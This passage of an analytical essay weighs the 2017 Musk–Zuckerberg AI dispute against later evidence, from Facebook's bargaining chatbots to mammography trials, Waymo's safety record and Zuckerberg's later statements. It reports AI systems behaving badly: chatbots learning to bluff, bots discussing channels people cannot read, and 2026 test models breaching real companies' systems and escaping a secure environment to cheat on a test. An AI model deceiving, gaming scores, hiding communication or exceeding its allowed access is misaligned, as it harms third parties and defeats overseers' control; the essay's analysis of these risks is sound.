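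Nick Thieme made a similar case in Slate, which AIwire quotes. He thought forecasts that AI would push unemployment to 50 per cent were almost certainly alarmist, but he took estimates as high as 25 per cent seriously and called this "a different hell from the one Musk envisions". AIwire objected that Musk had envisioned it too, since he had told the governors that job losses were about "the scariest problem to me". Musk's speech is also slight evidence against Ng and Etzioni's complaint about distraction, since he warned of both dangers within the same hour. Neither Ng nor Etzioni showed that talk of superintelligence reduced governments' attention to jobs.

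Other writers questioned the two men's motives. Gizmodo observed that both stood to gain from machine learning that automates jobs and concentrates control of the digital economy. An opinion piece in Quartz accused Musk of not acting on the fears he voiced and called Zuckerberg's reply good publicity.

AIwire complained mainly that Musk and Zuckerberg seemed to be talking past each other about different forms of AI. This explains much of their disagreement. Zuckerberg's examples were cars and diagnosis, which need only narrow AI, while Musk's gravest warnings concerned machines far more capable than people, so both could have been right. But they would still have disagreed if they had defined their terms, because Zuckerberg had judged general AI remote in 2016 and rejected the slowdown that Musk wanted.

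### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

A week after the broadcast, newspapers reported what looked like a doomsday story from Zuckerberg's own laboratory. It began with an experiment that Facebook had announced on 14 June (AFP, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise*, 2017). In the experiment, described in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to bargain in English over books, hats and balls.

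Two players see the same five to seven items and have to divide them. Each player has a private list of what every item is worth, and the whole collection is worth ten points to each. Some items have value for both players, so they cannot both score ten. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing three balls, two books and a hat. Ann gets three points for each ball, one for the hat and none for the books. Ben gets three points for each book, four for the hat and none for the balls. Ann should take the balls and Ben the books, which leaves the hat. If Ann admits that the books are worthless to her, she has little to offer for the hat. If she pretends to want the books and then gives them up in exchange for the hat, she scores ten and Ben six.

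The researchers first paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play the game against each other, which produced 5,808 conversations. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would write next, but the resulting chatbot, though fluent, gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning. The chatbot played thousands of games against another chatbot, and training made the words it had used more likely when it scored above its running average and less likely when it scored below. Words near the end of a conversation counted most. Each step back towards the beginning reduced the weight by 5 per cent, so a word ten steps before the end had about 60 per cent of the weight of the last.

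They also added a planning method they called rollouts. Before each turn, the program generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average score.

The score depended only on the deal, so it did not reward staying in English. Lewis and colleagues described both the resulting problem and their remedy in the June paper, well before the headlines. When both chatbots learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers let only one learn and kept the other as a fixed model that imitated people. They also trained the learner on the human conversations for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

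The paper also reported that in some games the chatbot asked for an item that was worth nothing to it and later conceded it as a "compromise", as Ann does with the books. The people in the training conversations were generally honest, so a chatbot that only imitated them would rarely bluff, but bluffing could raise the score. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". The word suggests more of a mind than the program had, but the result is a small, real example of training on a score producing behaviour that nobody had programmed.

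The chatbots then played against people, who thought they were dealing with other people. The average scores count every failed negotiation as zero:

| Chatbot | Its score | The person's score | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

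The version with both methods was the only one to outscore its human opponents, but it bargained so hard that more than 40% of games ended without a deal. Overall, it scored no higher than the chatbot that only imitated people.

The press ignored nearly all of this and focused on the chatbots' drift from English. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", as quoted in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*. Many reports implied that Facebook had shut the chatbots down out of fear.

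The chatbots' supposed language was a crude shorthand. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Kahn explains that the researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, and the shorthand was useless for that, so they changed the training and carried on. The Register also rejected the panic, though it wrongly described the change as fixing a software bug. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student working at OpenAI, told The Register that such codes were a "very general phenomenon" when programs have to cooperate on a simple task, and "nothing to be concerned about".

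Zachary Lipton, who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University as a professor, told The Register that the chatbots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He partly blamed such coverage on corporate laboratories that promoted their work too aggressively. Facebook's own announcement partly supports his criticism, since the company had written that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating" and that its bots could "think intelligently about what to say".

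A similar story appeared in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to discuss setting up channels that people could not read. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which some people expect machine intelligence to escape human control. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the 2017 experiment, told Kahn that it felt like watching the same film again, with people ascribing intentions to things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations".

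The mechanisms were different, however. Facebook's chatbots drifted from English because a shorthand helped them score. The Moltbook agents were language models that had stopped learning, and Kahn thinks they were probably repeating the sort of thing that bots say in science fiction and people say on Reddit. Batra suspected that the agents' training text included press coverage of his experiment. But Kahn wrote that if developers build agents that keep learning by reinforcement while working with one another, those agents might develop codes that people would struggle to decipher or monitor.

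## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Zuckerberg's "five to 10 years" run from July 2022 to July 2027. As of December 2026, seven months remain, and enough has happened to check his forecast. There is also new evidence on whether warnings held AI back, whether engineers can make AI safe as they build it, and whether dangerous AI is still far off.

### Better diagnosis and safer cars

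According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The largest breast-screening result comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either standard screening or screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

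Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms did not increase, since 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening does not catch and doctors diagnose before the next appointment or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference of 12%. ecancer, a cancer news site, credited AI with this reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the 18% figure just meets that test.

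This is the kind of improvement Zuckerberg promised, and it came within the period he gave. But the published results are about detection, not how many lives AI saved. The trial also didn't test his hope that AI would bring good care to people who would otherwise go without, because every woman in it already had access to a national screening programme. The time AI saved radiologists may matter more for that. Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers the use of AI in Germany. A trial that measured deaths in a country with few radiologists would test both whether AI saves lives and whether it brings good care to people who lack it.

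Driverless cars had a worse start. In March 2018, eight months after the broadcast, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

The record since then is much better, at least for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It calculates that average drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over the same distance. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with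 any injury.

Waymo's own staff produced those figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, has found something similar. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, however, the overall crash rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

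Neither comparison settles whether the cars prevent deaths. At the average Musk cited in 2016, one death for every 89 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If deaths occur independently, the chance that average drivers would have none at all is

e^(−271.3/89) ≈ 0.05.

Even a perfect record would therefore be barely enough to distinguish Waymo from an average driver by the usual statistical standard. The calculation is rough because Musk's figure covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no cities that get much snow.

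The larger problem for Zuckerberg's forecast is that Waymo's cars drive so few miles. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars account for roughly one mile in 15,000. At Musk's average, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over 208 million miles, so the cars could save at most two or three lives a year at that pace. Zuckerberg was right that AI could drive more safely than people do, but it has hardly changed the number of road deaths. More miles will settle the question about deaths, especially if Waymo's competitors also publish their mileage, which the law does not require.

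### What set the pace

Zuckerberg suspected that people who argued against AI were holding these benefits back. In breast screening, the known delays had other causes. The Swedish team spent 20 months recruiting women and then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. A trial of any screening method would have taken about as long.

The Google self-driving project that became Waymo began in 2009, five years before Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Regulators have usually stepped in over a particular fault, which requires no view about superintelligence. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles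 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Eight days later California ordered the company off its freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) traces the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026).

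The most prominent warning of the period had little visible effect even on the work it aimed to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Musk signed, asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, but not to pause work on cars or mammograms. No leading laboratory stopped training those systems.

Warnings could still have had an indirect effect. A frightened voter may oppose robotaxis, and a nervous hospital manager may put off buying software. Nobody appears to have separated this effect from ordinary caution about new cars and medical devices. To do so, a researcher would need to compare places where the same product was available but alarm about AI differed, or find decisions that officials attributed to that alarm. Until somebody does, Zuckerberg's suggestion that the warnings lead to deaths remains a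 guess, though nobody has disproved it.

### Fixing faults after release

Waymo's troubles are also a fair test of Zuckerberg's view that people build a technology first and make it safe afterwards, which he illustrated with aeroplanes. In late November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo could not easily have foreseen every way a road crew might close a lane, and it learned from cars on the road. A recall corrects the fault across a whole fleet, whereas when a human driver makes a mistake, only that driver learns from it.

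More worrying failures occurred in tests of AI models' hacking ability. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. Zuckerberg still runs Meta, Facebook's parent company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), describes the company's case. Irregular, a firm that tests models for Meta, set up an evaluation wrongly and gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw at another company. Irregular said that the model had not broken out of its test environment and that no problems remained unresolved.

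Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that two OpenAI models left a secure environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Like the trading AI in Musk's example, they pursued a score in a way their owners did not want. The harm was far smaller than a war, but the problem is no longer hypothetical.

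Zuckerberg's defenders can point out that these failures were limited and that engineers could study them and tighten their tests. The failures also occurred during testing, which is meant to find problems early, and not while customers were using the products.

People can fix only what they notice. Katie Moussouris, who runs a firm that helps companies manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour. Google's model had entered three companies in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes, and Google confirmed it only months later. Four companies had the same general kind of failure, several of them with the same outside tester, so the lesson did not spread in time. Aviation does better because investigators publish their findings and regulators make every airline act on them.

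None of this is strong evidence about extinction, because people survived every failure on record. A long list of repaired faults is good evidence that people can repair faults of that size, but weak evidence about a system capable enough to prevent the repair. Although no safe experiment could directly test whether people could repair such a system, they can track whether developers catch failures sooner as models improve. Zuckerberg's approach becomes more credible if developers do, but the comparison with aeroplanes fails if models get better at causing harm faster than developers get better at detecting it.

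### Whether the danger is still remote

In 2016 Zuckerberg thought the danger was remote, partly because AI could not apply an idea from one field to another. That technical obstacle has largely gone. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models, which learn mainly from text, control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Two months earlier, according to Live Science, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The narrow systems of 2017 could do neither of these things. Most of the leading researchers in Toby Walsh's survey had expected machines as smart as people to take at least another 50 years, which now looks much too slow.

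Some forecasters think very little time is left. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its contributors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is limited support for so large a claim. Before this update, even the member who expected such AI soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029, so the forecast has shifted a lot in one revision and could shift again.

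Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will take much longer to change, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks, where AI does worse. Their scepticism is quite different from Zuckerberg's in 2016, in that they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they doubt that superintelligence must follow.

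The disagreement is now about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If progress then speeds up sharply and extends to open-ended work, the forecasters will have been right about capability. If each improvement has to wait for experiments and slow institutions, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right. The next two or three years should provide much of the answer. Neither outcome would show that a very capable machine is dangerous, since a machine can be powerful and still do what people want. But Zuckerberg's main reason for calling the danger remote was that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and that reason is weak in 2026.

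### Zuckerberg's later statements

Zuckerberg's own view of the timing has changed. In April 2018 he was still talking about existing systems. He told US senators that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand", and that he did not want this to be true in 10 or 20 years. The admission is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that machines would overtake people only if people programmed them to. But he was answering a question about transparency and did not mention catastrophe.

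Meta was among seven companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before releasing them, according to AllSides' *White House Says Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree to AI Safeguards* (2023). A year later, in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg discussed unintended harm from AI. He put most of the catastrophic "science fiction scenarios" in that category, and argued that models anyone can download would be safer because more people could inspect them. His tone was dismissive, but he was now responding to the worry with arguments.

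By July 2025, Zuckerberg had changed his mind about how far off superintelligence was. In *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that developing it was "now in sight", nine years after he had said that people were nowhere near understanding intelligence. He also wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away.

In 2026 Zuckerberg turned to who should control AI. He said in July that a single benevolent superintelligence "simultaneously aligned with everyone at once" was impossible (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). This partly answers the question of which humans a machine would serve, which he had left open in 2016. In an essay the next month, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe (Griffin and Wagner,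 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He wanted as many people and businesses as possible to have it. Wide access would limit the power of any one company, but it would also give dangerous tools to more people, and it does not by itself make any of the machines safe.

His fullest recent statement on safety is a social media post from September 2026. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that laboratories have a strong incentive to make AI do what people want, because customers will reject agents that ignore their wishes and courts can hold companies liable for harm. He added that Meta had delayed its AI agent Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". So he accepts that a delay can be worthwhile, at least when the company itself chooses it.

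The incentives he describes are real but incomplete. Customers have good reason to abandon an agent that disobeys them, but less reason to abandon one that serves them by harming third parties, such as the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026. Legal liability gives third parties some protection, but it cannot deter a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

In the same post he wrote that using most computing power to serve people, instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", was among the best ways to develop AI safely. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which in turn builds still better AI, and it is central to many predicted catastrophes. His words suggest that he now considers one route to disaster worth avoiding, whereas in 2016 he found the whole idea far-fetched. He did not say he expected a catastrophe, however, and he did not withdraw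 his 2017 remark.

Zuckerberg has been more consistent in resisting a general slowdown. That September Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all called for "pacing" AI development, and *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) criticises him for not joining them. He backed a voluntary agreement instead. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the first draft.

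The accord was one page long and set no penalties or timetable. The White House has since given some dates. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord gives nobody the power to halt work across the industry, a power Musk had wanted a regulator to have.
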